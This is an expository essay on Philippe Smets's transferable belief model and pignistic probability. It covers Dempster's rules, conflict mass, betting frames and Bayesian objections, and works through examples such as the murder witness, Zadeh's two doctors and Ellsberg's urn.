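# The transferable belief model and pignistic probability

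## How the model represents and updates belief

The transferable belief model describes mathematically how an agent can hold beliefs of varying strength, revise them as evidence comes in, and act on them. Philippe Smets, who worked at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, developed it from the late 1970s until his death in 2005. He meant it as a rival to Bayesian probability, the standard theory in which degrees of belief obey the probability calculus. In Smets's model, an agent can commit belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among the members. For example, the agent can strongly believe that the killer is one of two men without committing any belief to either man individually.

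The mathematics behind the model dates from 1967, when the statistician Arthur Dempster considered a known probability distribution on one space and a mapping from each of its points to a set of points in another. Events in the second space then have only upper and lower probabilities. Glenn Shafer's book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976) used the same formulas for a person's degrees of belief. Smets took them up in a 1978 thesis on medical diagnosis, which Smets lists in *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty* as the first statement of a Bayes' theorem for belief functions. *The transferable belief model* (Smets and Kennes, 1994) set out the whole model. Many writers call all of this "Dempster–Shafer theory", but Smets rejected that label in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (2000) because it covers several theories in which the same formulas have different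 meanings.

In Smets's model, an agent holds and updates beliefs as belief functions at the credal level (from *credo*, I believe). To make a decision, the agent converts them into an ordinary probability function, the pignistic probability, at the pignistic level (from *pignus*, a bet) and picks the act with the highest expected utility. Smets agrees with Bayesians that coherent decisions need probabilities, but he denies that the probabilities an agent bets with must also be the agent's beliefs. If he is right, the usual argument from rational betting does not show that beliefs at the credal level must be probabilities.

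### Mass, belief and plausibility

The agent starts from a frame of discernment Ω, a finite set of mutually exclusive possibilities. A mass function m assigns each subset of the frame a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. The mass m(A) is the part of the agent's belief that supports A and, for lack of information, supports no smaller part of A. Two further quantities follow from the masses:

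bel(A) = the sum of m(X) over all non-empty X ⊆ A

pl(A) = the sum of m(X) over all X with X ∩ A ≠ ∅

Belief, bel(A), is the support A already has. Plausibility, pl(A), is the most support A could end up with, since mass on a set that only overlaps A might later move inside A. They are related by pl(A) = bel(Ω) − bel(not-A). If all the mass lies on single outcomes, bel and pl are equal and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. The vacuous belief function, with m(Ω) = 1, is the opposite extreme and represents total ignorance. Every proper subset of Ω then has belief 0, and every non-empty set has plausibility 1.

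A murder case from Smets shows how the model differs from Bayesian practice. A judge begins with equal belief in a male and a female killer. A witness whom the judge considers reliable to degree 0.7 then testifies that the killer is male. A Bayesian judge averages over whether the witness is reliable and gets 1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85 for "male". Smets puts 0.7 on {male} and leaves the other 0.3 on the whole frame, because an unreliable witness tells the judge nothing about the killer's sex. So bel(male) = 0.7, bel(not male) = 0, and pl(not male) = 0.3.

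The disagreement is over the extra 0.15. Smets would add it only if someone had picked the murderer at random from a population that was half male. A Bayesian can fairly reply that the agent in the story began with equal belief in the two sexes, and that 0.85 takes this into account. But in Smets's model equal belief need not mean 0.5 each, because an agent with no evidence has zero belief in each.

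Suppose that the only male suspects are Phil and Tom, so that the 0.7 lies on {Phil, Tom}, and the judge then learns that Phil is not the killer. The whole 0.7 moves to {Tom}, and this transfer gives the model its name. The judge never has to decide how much of the 0.7 belongs to each man, whereas a Bayesian must decide that before conditioning. Smets and Kennes used this difference in a test case about suspects called Peter, Paul and Mary.

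### Conditioning and combination

In general, when an agent learns that every possibility outside A is ruled out, the mass on each set X moves to X ∩ A. This is Dempster's rule of conditioning:

m_A(B) = the sum of m(B ∪ X) over all X ⊆ not-A, for B ⊆ A, and 0 for any other B

bel_A(B) = bel(B ∪ not-A) − bel(not-A)

pl_A(B) = pl(A ∩ B)

Most evidence does not rule anything out for certain. When two pieces of evidence each come with their own mass function, m₁ and m₂, Dempster's rule of combination multiplies the masses and intersects the sets:

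m₁₂(C) = the sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) over all A and B with A ∩ B = C

Conditioning on A is the special case in which one of the mass functions puts everything on A.

Suppose a second witness, reliable to degree 0.6, also says that the killer is male. Combining the two testimonies leaves 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 on the whole frame and puts the rest on {male}, so bel(male) rises to 0.88. If the second witness says "female" instead, {male} keeps 0.28, {female} gets 0.18 and the frame gets 0.12. The remaining 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 goes to the empty set, because {male} and {female} have no elements in common.

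The combination rule applies only to distinct pieces of evidence, because combining a piece of evidence with itself counts it twice. Smets gives the example of two colleagues, one of whom has pooled the testimony of witnesses 1 and 2 and the other that of witnesses 2 and 3. Combining their reports by Dempster's rule gives witness 2 double weight. Klawonn and Smets, in *The Dynamic of Belief in the Transferable Belief Model and Specialization-Generalization Matrices* (1992), call two bodies of evidence distinct if no informative third piece of evidence follows from both. This definition is logically clear but hard to check in practice, and in 2000 Smets still called distinctness "an ill-defined concept". In their foreword to Yager and Liu's collection *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (2007), Dempster and Shafer list several questions that people had been asking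 since the 1980s, including how to tell whether bodies of evidence are independent.

### Mass on the empty set

Shafer's version of the theory does not allow mass on the empty set. It deletes whatever lands there and rescales the rest so that it sums to 1. Lotfi Zadeh's 1984 review of Shafer's book made the standard case against this, with two doctors who examine one patient. One gives 0.99 to disease A and 0.01 to disease B. The other gives 0.99 to disease C and 0.01 to B. The products are:

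| | Second doctor: C, 0.99 | Second doctor: B, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: A, 0.99 | empty set, 0.9801 | empty set, 0.0099 |
| First doctor: B, 0.01 | empty set, 0.0099 | B, 0.0001 |

Only 0.0001 of the belief mass stays on diagnosis B, and the other 0.9999 goes to the empty set. After rescaling, B has belief 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

That answer makes sense if both doctors are fully reliable, because the first gave C no mass and the second gave A none, which leaves only B. But rescaling removes the warning that they are probably not both reliable. Smets leaves the 0.9999 on the empty set. In *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (1992, online since 2013), he dates this decision to a conversation with Zadeh and Ronald Yager in an Acapulco restaurant in 1980, and interprets m(∅) as the amount of conflict in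 the agent's evidence. Conditioning on A changes m(∅) to m(∅) + bel(not-A), so any belief the agent had placed in possibilities now ruled out is added to the existing conflict.

Smets gives two arguments against rescaling. The first is that plausibility is by definition the most support a set could get, so pl(A) should not go up when the agent learns A, but rescaling raises it. He admits that this argument depends on his own definition of plausibility. In the second, a random device chooses between two belief functions, picking the first with probability p. Until the agent sees the outcome, the right belief is the weighted average of the two. Smets requires that averaging and conditioning give the same result in either order, with the same p, and he proves that this holds only if the lost mass is not redistributed among the remaining possibilities.

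A Bayesian has good reason to reject the requirement that p stay fixed. If A was much more likely under one of the two belief functions, then learning A is evidence about which one the device chose, and p should change. The proof shows what follows from keeping p fixed, but not whether one should. I think there is a better, practical argument for keeping m(∅), which doesn't rely on a theorem, that an agent should be able to see how badly its sources conflict.

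Mass can also reach the empty set because the frame omits the truth. An agent lists the possibilities it can think of, and evidence for anything else puts mass on the empty set. Smets calls this the open-world case, and says that m(∅) then stands for the belief the agent would have given to the possibilities it failed to conceive. An agent cannot tell from m(∅) alone whether its sources conflict or its list is incomplete. There is also no threshold above which conflict becomes unacceptable. Smets says only that the larger m(∅) is, the more seriously the agent should reconsider its evidence, perhaps by discounting the less reliable source, and that how to do so depends on information from outside the model.

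Smets did not always drop the rescaling. The 1994 paper, as reprinted by Yager and Liu, assumes a closed world, in which the truth is certainly in the frame, and divides by 1 − bel(not-A) when conditioning. *About Updating* (1991, online since 2013) compares the two versions. Unlike the rescaled rule, which fails when pl(A) = 0, the unscaled rule always gives an answer.

### Why belief functions

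Smets's most direct argument against probability at the credal level is about ignorance. Someone has written three propositions on pieces of paper labelled A, B and C. The agent knows that exactly one is true and has no idea what any of them says. By symmetry the agent believes each to the same degree α. Smets adds that the agent has no reason to believe C more or less than "A or B", so that also gets α. No probability function can satisfy this, because it would need α = 2α while the three αs sum to 1. Belief functions obey a weaker inequality,

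bel(A ∪ B) ≥ bel(A) + bel(B) − bel(A ∩ B),

which here gives α ≥ 2α and so α = 0, the vacuous belief function.

The argument depends on its comparison of C with "A or B". A Bayesian will say that there is reason to favour the disjunction because it can come true in two ways out of three. Smets has to reply that the number of labels is not evidence, since somebody else could have divided the same possibilities differently. That is a reasonable view of evidence, but the argument assumes it without proving it. The argument also cannot single out belief functions by itself, because a measure that gave every one of these propositions the value 1, as plausibility does, would satisfy the same equalities.

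In *Quantifying Beliefs by Belief Functions* (1993), Smets sets out axioms for a "credibility function", which assigns each proposition a number from 0 to 1 and gives equal numbers to propositions that the agent's evidence makes equivalent. Further axioms govern what happens when the agent merges possibilities, splits them into finer ones without new evidence (refinement), or learns something (conditioning). Under a closure axiom, any measure of belief can be derived from measures on less specific frames. Among the functions that satisfy these axioms, those with the smallest admissible values under conditioning and refinement are belief functions, and those with the largest are plausibility functions.

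Smets answers critics of the axioms by arguing that probability theory satisfies nearly all of them, so rejecting them may mean rejecting probability as well. The exception weakens this reply. By Smets's own account, probability cannot satisfy both the mixture requirement and a preservation property (roughly, that learning something one had not ruled out leaves one's certainties intact), so a Bayesian can accept everything else and reject that pair. Smets (1997) revised the list of requirements and presented it more modestly, as a way to compare normative models by asking which requirements one is willing to accept.

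The requirement that masses be nonnegative was particularly hard to justify. Any assignment of belief to sets can be rewritten as masses, but some assignments need negative ones. Suppose an agent gives 0 to each of three outcomes and 0.5 to each pair. These values satisfy the inequality above, but each pair then has mass 0.5, for a total of 1.5, so the whole frame needs a mass of −0.5 to bring the sum to 1. These beliefs are reasonable, since they are exactly what follows from knowing only that no outcome has a chance above one half, but belief functions exclude them. Smets (2003) defends the exclusion by assuming that every revision of belief amounts to multiplying the initial beliefs by a matrix, which implies that masses cannot be negative. Someone who does not already think of belief as a substance that evidence moves around has little reason to accept that assumption.

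### Where Dempster's rule comes from

The updating rules also follow from the idea of moving mass. Smets (1990) had already derived the combination rule from axioms, but the derivation by Klawonn and Smets is easier to follow. They describe a piece of evidence by numbers s(A, B), each giving the share of the mass on A that moves to B when the agent learns the evidence. For each A, the shares sum to 1. Mass can move only to subsets, so s(A, B) = 0 unless B ⊆ A.

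Suppose the evidence rules out everything outside C. All mass must then end up inside C, and mass that started on A must stay inside A, so it ends up somewhere within A ∩ C. To decide where, Klawonn and Smets use the principle of minimal commitment, under which the agent never gives a set more support than the evidence justifies. Formally, the agent picks the admissible result with the highest plausibilities. For example, an agent who knows only that bel({a}) = 0.3 and bel({b, c}) = 0.5 should put the remaining 0.2 on {a, b, c} rather than on a smaller set. In conditioning, the principle moves all the mass from A to A ∩ C itself, rather than to smaller sets within it, which is Dempster's rule of conditioning.

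The derivation of the combination rule also requires that the order of the evidence not matter. An agent in total ignorance has all its mass on Ω. New evidence spreads this mass over various sets B in shares s(Ω, B), which are the masses the new evidence would justify on its own. If the agent then learns C, each share moves to B ∩ C. If the agent learns C first, all the mass moves to C, and the new evidence then spreads it in shares s(C, B). The two results must agree, so the shares out of C are the new evidence's masses conditioned on C. The same holds for every other starting set, and the multiply-and-intersect rule follows.

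The conclusion that only one rule is possible depends almost entirely on the assumptions. Each piece of evidence must move fixed shares of mass, whatever the agent believed before, and the pieces of evidence must be distinct. Mass may move only from a set of outcomes to its subsets. Bayes' rule breaks this condition because it gives the probability of an excluded outcome to the remaining outcomes. Klawonn and Smets say their conclusions still hold if one rescales the masses at the end, and this does recover Bayes' rule when all mass is on single outcomes.

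All these derivations assume that belief in each proposition is a single number. Smets starts by supposing that an agent can always compare its beliefs in any two propositions, and remarks that this is "not so innocuous", because it excludes theories that represent belief by a set of probability functions.

### Not a lower bound on a hidden probability

Those excluded theories are the ones people most often confuse with Smets's. In his model, bel is the belief itself, with no underlying probability function at the credal level. The confusion arises because any belief function with no mass on the empty set has a family of probability functions P with bel(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ pl(A) for every A. Readers may take one of these to be the agent's real probability, or the true chance, and treat bel as only the lower limit of what is known about it. Smets calls this confusion a poison in the literature.

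The two readings use the same numbers until the agent learns something, but they can give different results after conditioning. On the lower-probability reading, the agent conditions every P in the family on the new information and takes the lowest result. In the witness example, {Phil, Tom} has mass 0.7 and the frame {Phil, Tom, a woman} has mass 0.3. One compatible probability function gives Phil 0.7, Tom 0 and the woman 0.3, so Tom's probability is still 0 after Phil is cleared. Another gives Tom probability 1, which also stays the same. The lower-probability agent can therefore say only that Tom's probability lies between 0 and 1, while Smets's agent has bel(Tom) = 0.7. If the witness's word really does transfer to Tom, the lower-probability agent has discarded good evidence, but if there is a fact about how the 0.7 was split between the two men, Smets's agent has claimed support that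 may not exist.

Real chances complicate the picture, because then there is a probability function P. *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (Smets, 1994) covers the case of an agent who knows that a random process will decide the outcome but knows its probabilities only in part. If the chances are fully known, bel(A) equals the chance of A. If there are two outcomes and the chance of success lies between a and b, then bel(success) = a, the lower bound. With three outcomes, belief can differ from the lower bound. Suppose the chances of A, B and C are either (0.5, 0, 0.5) or (0.5, 0.5, 0). The chance of A is 0.5 in both cases, but Smets's construction gives bel(A) = 1/3. On the coarser frame of A against not-A, it gives 0.5. Smets accepts the difference as a consequence of the change of frame, but it is in tension with a principle he and Kennes adopted the same year,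 that belief in a proposition does not depend on how finely the agent has divided up the alternatives.

Dempster and Shafer did not follow Smets in separating belief functions from probability. In their foreword to Yager and Liu, they say they have long thought the theory of belief functions is best regarded as a way of using probability.

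## How beliefs become betting probabilities

To make a decision, an agent in Smets's model converts its belief function into the pignistic probability, BetP. For each outcome x,

BetP(x) = the sum, over all sets A that contain x, of m(A) / (|A| × (1 − m(∅)))

where |A| is the number of outcomes in A. The agent divides each mass equally among the members of its set, and then scales everything up to make good any mass on the empty set.

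In the murder case, half of the 0.3 on the whole frame goes to each sex, so BetP(male) = 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85, which is the Bayesian judge's figure. Smets's judge believes "male" to degree 0.7 but bets on it at 0.85. With Zadeh's two doctors, B is the only disease with any mass, and dividing its 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 gives BetP(B) = 1. This division hides the conflict just before the agent acts, so an agent that wants to take it into account has to check m(∅) separately.

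### Deriving the formula

Smets derives the formula from an example about buying a drink. A host knows that one of two friends will visit and that a fair coin will decide which. The host can buy only one drink (coke, wine or beer) and has a belief function for what each friend would want. The host can convert each belief function into betting probabilities and average the two. Alternatively, the host can first average the belief functions, which gives a belief about what the visitor will want, and then convert the result into betting probabilities. Smets thinks both methods should give the same answer. If the host knows only that the first friend wants coke or wine and that the second wants beer, both give coke 1/4, wine 1/4 and beer 1/2.

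The general requirement is that the conversion be linear, meaning that a weighted average of two belief functions must convert to the same weighted average of their betting probabilities. Smets adds two axioms that he considers hardly open to dispute. Relabelling the outcomes must not change their probabilities (anonymity), and impossible events must get probability zero.

When no mass lies on the empty set, every mass function is a weighted average of belief functions that each put all their mass on one set, with the masses as weights. By linearity, we can convert each of these belief functions to probabilities and take the same weighted average of the results. If all the mass is on a set A, the agent knows only that the truth is in A. Outcomes outside A are impossible, so they get probability zero. Swapping the members of A doesn't change the belief function, so by anonymity they each get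 probability 1/|A|. Multiplying these probabilities by m(A) and summing over all sets A gives the formula for BetP.

Linearity alone is not quite enough to single out this conversion, although Denœux (2019) says it is in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*. A rule that gives each mass to whichever member of the set comes first in the alphabet is also linear, and anonymity is needed to exclude it.

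The derivation does not extend to conflict mass, the mass on the empty set. Suppose the host's evidence about the first friend puts 0.5 on coke and 0.5 on the empty set, while the second friend certainly wants wine. Converting each belief function to probabilities and then averaging gives coke and wine 1/2 each. Averaging first gives 0.25 on coke, 0.5 on wine and 0.25 on the empty set, and dividing by 0.75 then gives coke 1/3 and wine 2/3. The two results differ because dividing by 1 − m(∅) is not linear, and the rest of the formula depends on linearity. Smets had objected to Shafer's rescaling for much the same reason. The host could rescale each belief function before averaging, but Smets refused to rescale at the credal level.

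### Why linearity?

Smets also gave two more general arguments for linearity. In *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (1990, online since 2013), he considers any measure of belief that never gives a set less than it gives a part of that set. A random device picks one of two such measures, with probabilities α and 1 − α. Smets assumes that the combined belief in a proposition depends only on the two separate beliefs in it, through a function F that is continuous and strictly increasing, with F(x, x) = x. If the agent combines four measures in pairs and then combines the pairs, the pairing should not matter:

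F(F(x, y), F(u, v)) = F(F(x, u), F(y, v))

The functions that satisfy this equation are weighted averages, possibly on a distorted scale. The law of total probability requires probabilities to average on the ordinary scale. Since probability functions are among the measures the argument covers, F must be the ordinary weighted average, with weights α and 1 − α, for all of those measures. The betting probabilities must therefore be linear in the beliefs.

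A critic can dispute two assumptions in this argument. Smets assumes that the same function F applies to every measure of belief, which lets him extend a rule about probabilities to belief functions. He also assumes that betting probabilities depend only on beliefs, because beliefs guide action. Under this assumption, betting probabilities cannot reflect an agent's dislike of acting when information is missing.

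Smets (2005) argued that linearity is unavoidable for anyone who accepts expected utility theory. The drink example makes this plausible. A host who maximises expected utility values each drink by averaging its worth if the first friend comes and its worth if the second does, and so uses the averaged probabilities. If converting the averaged beliefs gave other probabilities, the host might buy a different drink depending on whether the averaging or the conversion came first. Denœux and Shenoy (2019), in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions*, call the 2005 argument "quite technical and not very compelling". Linearity does seem hard to avoid for an agent that already wants a single probability function for its decisions, but the argument gives no reason to accept linearity to someone who rejects that starting point.

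### Equal shares under ignorance

Anonymity introduces the equal shares, which have long been disputed. Under the principle of indifference, also called the principle of insufficient reason, an agent with no reason to favour any outcome gives them all the same probability. Smets rejected this principle as an account of belief. Yet in his 1990 paper he calls his own result the "generalized insufficient reason principle" and credits others with proposing it in 1982 on intuitive grounds.

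An example in Jaffray and Wakker's *Decision Making with Belief Functions* (1994) shows what the principle adds. A television retailer must decide at closing time whether to serve a last customer, and the profit depends on the price range of the set the customer buys. Of the retailer's customers, 60% own a low-price set, 30% a medium-price set and 10% a high-price set. Customers buy in the same range as before or in the next one up, but the retailer doesn't know how likely each is. So {low, medium} has mass 0.6, {medium, high} has 0.3 and {high} has 0.1. BetP is then 0.3 for low, 0.45 for medium and 0.25 for high. These are the probabilities that would result if half the owners of low- and medium-price sets traded up, but nothing in the retailer's information supports that proportion.

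Smets can answer that the retailer does not believe it either. The equal shares are used only to make the decision, and if the retailer later learns more, he updates the undivided 0.6. But in a single choice under total ignorance, an agent using BetP still acts exactly like a Bayesian who applies the principle of indifference to the same list of outcomes. BetP is therefore open to the standard complaint about that Bayesian, that the answer depends on how one draws up the list.

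### An investment decision

Denœux illustrates the method with an investor choosing among stocks, whose payoffs depend on which of three economic scenarios occurs. The evidence gives mass 0.4 to state 1, 0.2 to states 1 and 2 together, 0.1 to state 3, and 0.3 to all three. State 1 gets 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6, and states 2 and 3 get 0.2 each. Leaving out a fifth stock that does no better than the first in any state, the payoffs and scores are:

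| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected utility under BetP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 37 | 25 | 23 | 31.8 |
| Act 2 | 49 | 70 | 2 | 43.8 |
| Act 3 | 4 | 96 | 1 | 21.8 |
| Act 4 | 22 | 76 | 25 | 33.4 |

The investor picks act 2. Using BetP amounts to valuing each set at the mean payoff of its members, so averaging these means, weighted by mass, gives the same scores without computing BetP. For act 1, this is 0.4 × 37 + 0.2 × 31 + 0.1 × 23 + 0.3 × 28.33 = 31.8.

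### The betting frame

The betting probabilities depend on which outcomes the agent lists. In the murder case, on the frame {Phil, Tom, a woman}, the same testimony gives Phil and Tom a probability of 0.45 each. BetP(male) therefore rises from 0.85 to 0.9, although the agent has learned nothing new about the killer's sex.

Smets accepts this and makes the list an explicit part of the model, called the betting frame. In his example, a guard in a power plant sees two unfamiliar alarms. According to the manual, one alarm means that circuit C is in state C1 or C2, and the other means that circuit D is in state D1, D2 or D3. The guard knows nothing else about either circuit, so BetP(C1) = 1/2 and BetP(D1) = 1/3. On the next page, the guard reads that C is in state C1 exactly when D is in state D1. The two propositions are now equivalent, so a Bayesian guard must give them the same probability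 and decide whether to revise the 1/2 or the 1/3. Smets's guard believes both propositions to degree 0 before and after reading that page, so there is no belief to revise. The two betting probabilities differ because they are calculated on different betting frames.

This resolves the puzzle about belief, but the guard still needs a betting frame to act. Denœux shows that the choice of frame can change a decision, using the investment example under total ignorance, where BetP weights all states equally. On the three original states, act 4 averages 41 and act 2 averages 40.3, so the investor picks act 4. If state 1 is split in two according to whether there is life on Mars, the payoffs don't change, but state 1 counts twice. Act 2's average rises to 42.5, act 4's falls to 36.25, and the investor switches to act 2. The investor would then switch back to act 4 after learning that there is no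 life on Mars.

Smets has a better answer here than Denœux allows. Under the definition in the 2000 overview, two possibilities form a single element of the betting frame if the stakes on them must always be equal. Whether there is life on Mars makes no difference to any of the stocks, so the frame should not distinguish possibilities by it.

But the definition also has awkward consequences. Suppose someone also offers the investor a contract that pays 1 if state 1 occurs and there is life on Mars. The stakes on the two halves of state 1 can now differ, so the betting frame must separate them, and the investor switches from act 4 to act 2 because of a contract worth 0.25 that nobody would choose. Merging can also distort the odds. Denœux and Shenoy describe an urn of 1,000 balls with numbers from 1 to 1,000, where nobody knows how many balls carry each number. If the only bet on offer is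 on number 687, the stakes on all the other numbers are equal, so the betting frame is "687 or not" and BetP(687) is 1/2, but it is 1/1,000 if bets are available on every number.

These problems are hard to fix one at a time. Denœux reports a theorem of the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz about choice under total ignorance. They required that adding an option not reverse the choice among the old ones, that neither labels nor the deletion of duplicate states affect the choice, and that an act at least as good in every state never be the worse choice (dominance). Under some regularity assumptions, the choice can then depend only on the best and worst consequence of each act. Averaging over all the states, as BetP does, violates one of these conditions.

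### How far the frame can move the answer

The lower expected utility of an act is the mass-weighted average of the worst utility in each set. For act 1 in the investment example, with the original masses, it is 0.4 × 37 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.1 × 23 + 0.3 × 23 = 29. The upper expected utility uses the best utility in each set and is 35.6 for this act. Wilson (1993), in *Decision-making with belief functions and pignistic probabilities*, considered the pignistic probabilities for every refinement of the frame. The resulting expected utilities range between the lower and upper expected utilities. Splitting one state into very many parts gives it almost all the mass of every set that contains it, so an agent can get as close as it likes to either bound by choosing which states to split.

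Act 2 has bounds of 30.2 and 54.8, both higher than the corresponding bounds for any other act. Changing the frame can still change which act is chosen. If the investor splits state 1 into ten parts and state 3 into a thousand, BetP becomes roughly 0.58, 0.02 and 0.40 for the three states, and act 1 is then preferred to act 2, with 31.2 against 30.7.

Smets and his critics draw opposite conclusions from the theorem. Smets uses it to explain that the family of probability functions between bel and pl derives from bel, not the other way round, because collecting the BetP of every possible betting frame produces that family. Wilson says that the choice of frame is often largely arbitrary, so it is natural to consider all refinements together, which leads back to the standard approach with lower and upper expected utilities. Denœux adds that BetP may appeal partly because it seems to have no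 parameter to set, but that the frame acts as one.

Smets's reading is mathematically sound, but it doesn't determine which frame an agent should use. When a decision has a natural list of possibilities, such as a fixed set of diagnoses with a treatment for each, the agent can reasonably compute BetP on that list. Without such a list, an agent that reports a single expected utility hides how much that number depends on how someone divided up the possibilities.

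### Jaffray's dominance axiom

Jean-Yves Jaffray worked out the main alternative in *Linear utility theory for belief functions* (1989). He applied the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to justify expected utility (complete and transitive preferences, continuity and independence) to belief functions over consequences. An agent that satisfies these axioms must value a belief function at the average of U(A) over sets A, weighted by mass, where U(A) is the value to the agent of knowing only that the consequence will be in A. Expected utility under BetP has this form, with U(A) as the mean utility in A, and so does lower expected utility, with U(A) as the minimum.

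Jaffray's further axiom, dominance, separates them. If the worst member of A is at least as good as the worst member of B, and the best member of A is at least as good as the best of B, then the agent must like A at least as much as B. Two sets with the same worst and best members therefore have the same value, whatever lies in between. The mean depends on what lies in between, so the axiom rules BetP out. What remains is a mixture of the worst and best utilities:

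U(A) = α × (worst utility in A) + (1 − α) × (best utility in A)

The pessimism index α describes the agent's attitude to ambiguity and may depend on the two consequences. If α = 1 for every pair of consequences, the decision criterion is lower expected utility.

Denœux and Shenoy defend indifference between {$0, $1, $1,000} and {$0, $999, $1,000} by constructing acts that lead to these sets of prizes. This indifference seems odd at first, and an agent that values sets at their mean strongly prefers the second. Suppose there are four states, about which the agent knows nothing. One act pays $0, $1, $1,000 and $1,000 in these states, and the other pays $0, $0, $999 and $1,000. The first act pays at least as much in every state, but the mean-value agent ranks it lower because its set of possible prizes is {$0, $1, $1,000}. Other acts with the same two sets of prizes reverse the dominance. If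 only the set of prizes matters, then only indifference never favours a dominated act.

An agent can avoid this mistake by computing BetP on the four states instead of the prizes. The first act then scores 500.25 and the second 499.75, so the better act scores higher. In general, maximising expected utility with one probability function over the states never favours a dominated act. However, two acts with the same set of possible prizes can now have different values, so the agent must give up the idea that only the possible prizes matter. The dispute over dominance is therefore about whether the number of states should matter.

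Jaffray and Wakker argue that the number of states should not affect bets made under complete ignorance, since it carries no objective information. They acknowledge that this has a drawback. An agent might know nothing about which of three states holds and have to choose between two tickets for the same prize. One ticket wins only in the first state, and the other wins in the first two. Because either ticket might win or lose, their agent is indifferent, even though the second ticket is never worse and is better in one state. They reply that the agent never strictly prefers the worse ticket, and that Bayesians are also indifferent when the extra winning state has probability zero. But the agent in this example has no reason to treat the second state as negligible, and most people would want the second ticket. BetP, applied to the three states, gives the second ticket a 2/3 probability of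 winning and the first 1/3.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that tests how people behave when they know only some of the odds. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are each black or yellow, in unknown proportion, so {red} has mass 1/3 and {black, yellow} has mass 2/3. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet whose odds they know.

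No probability function can produce both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse. An agent using BetP gives each colour 1/3 and is indifferent in both cases. Changing the betting frame can make the agent share one of the common preferences but never both, since BetP is a probability function on every frame. Ranking the bets by lower expected utility does produce both. If utility is the amount of money, the lower expected utility is 33.3 for red and 0 for black, and 66.7 for "black or yellow" and 33.3 for "red or yellow".

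In another experiment that Denœux and Shenoy discuss, people choose one of six colours and win if a ball drawn from an urn has that colour. They know that the urn holds n balls and that exactly one is red, but they don't know the colours of the rest. BetP gives red a probability of 1/n and each other colour (n − 1)/(5n), so someone who bets by BetP should switch from red to another colour once n reaches 7. In informal trials, everyone still chose red at 7, and some people switched at 8 or above. This suggests a mild aversion to unknown odds, which a pessimism index can represent but BetP cannot.

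Smets says that his theory concerns an ideally rational agent, so human behaviour alone does not refute it. Many Bayesians also regard Ellsberg's preferences as mistakes. But Smets has less reason than they do to dismiss those preferences, because he uses belief functions to distinguish knowing that a third of the balls are red from not knowing how many are black. An agent that uses BetP keeps that distinction in its beliefs but ignores it when choosing a bet.

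## Bayesian objections about updating and sure loss

Smets accepts that an agent must use a probability function to price the bets it makes at any one moment. Otherwise it is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it finds acceptable individually but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent believes to degree 0.5 that the killer is Peter or Paul, but to degree 0 that it is Peter and to degree 0 that it is Paul. It uses these degrees as its prices for buying and selling tickets that pay 1 if the killer is someone named on the ticket. It will pay 0.5 for a ticket on "Peter or Paul" and give away a ticket on Peter and another on Paul. If either man is the killer, the agent collects 1 and pays out 1, and if neither is, no ticket pays, so it loses 0.5 in both cases.

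Pricing bets with BetP avoids this sure loss, because BetP is a probability function. Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955 that no Dutch book can be made against prices that obey the probability calculus. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, points out that the Bayesian argument needs this result, since otherwise everyone might be open to sure losses. To get from prices to beliefs, a Bayesian also needs the premise that degrees of belief match betting prices. Smets denies this premise, and Hájek gives other reasons to doubt it. For example, someone who needs a dollar for the bus may sensibly accept odds that don't reflect what they believe.

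A Bayesian can reply that Smets has protected belief functions by making them irrelevant to decisions. If an agent's choices depend on its beliefs only through BetP, then two agents with the same BetP make the same choices, however different their belief functions are. Smets takes this objection seriously, and wrote in 2000 that belief is not directly observable and that studying it without studying decisions is useless. Smets and Kennes say that a two-level model would be useless if it led to the same decisions as the Bayesian one.

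They describe two ways to detect an agent's belief function. The first is to compare bets on different betting frames. Suppose an agent bets at 4/9 that John will come tonight and at 5/9 that he won't. Someone then splits "John comes" in two, according to whether an unrelated and unknown proposition is true, and the agent bets at 7/27 on each half and 13/27 on John staying away. Only one mass function fits both sets of prices, with 2/9 on "comes", 3/9 on "stays away" and 4/9 on the set containing both, so the bets reveal the belief function. This works only because BetP depends on the betting frame, which a Bayesian counts as a fault. The second way is to wait until the agent learns something.

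### Peter, Paul and Mary

In Smets and Kennes's test case, a crime boss tosses a fair coin (a die in their version) to choose who will kill Mr. Jones. The boss picks Mary on heads and either Peter or Paul on tails, but nobody knows how the boss would choose between the two men. So {Mary} and {Peter, Paul} each have mass 0.5, and BetP is 0.5 for Mary and 0.25 for each man. A Bayesian who gives Peter and Paul equal probability makes the same bets.

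Peter then turns out to have an alibi. If the boss had not picked him, he would certainly have gone to the police station at the time of the killing, so the alibi is equivalent to his innocence. In Smets's model, the 0.5 on {Peter, Paul} moves to {Paul}, and Mary's betting probability stays at 1/2. A Bayesian instead conditions the original probabilities on the alibi and gets 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 for Mary.

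More generally, let r be the chance that the boss would pick Peter after tails. Bayes' rule then gives Mary

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r).

This is 2/3 when r = 1/2, and it equals the model's 1/2 only when r = 0, meaning the boss would never have picked Peter. Smets and Kennes agree that a Bayesian would need this assumption and that the evidence doesn't support it. They reply that only a Bayesian needs it, because their own agent assigns no probabilities to Peter versus Paul. Yet if Paul had been cleared instead, their agent would again give Mary 1/2, which for a Bayesian requires r = 1, so no single value of r produces both answers.

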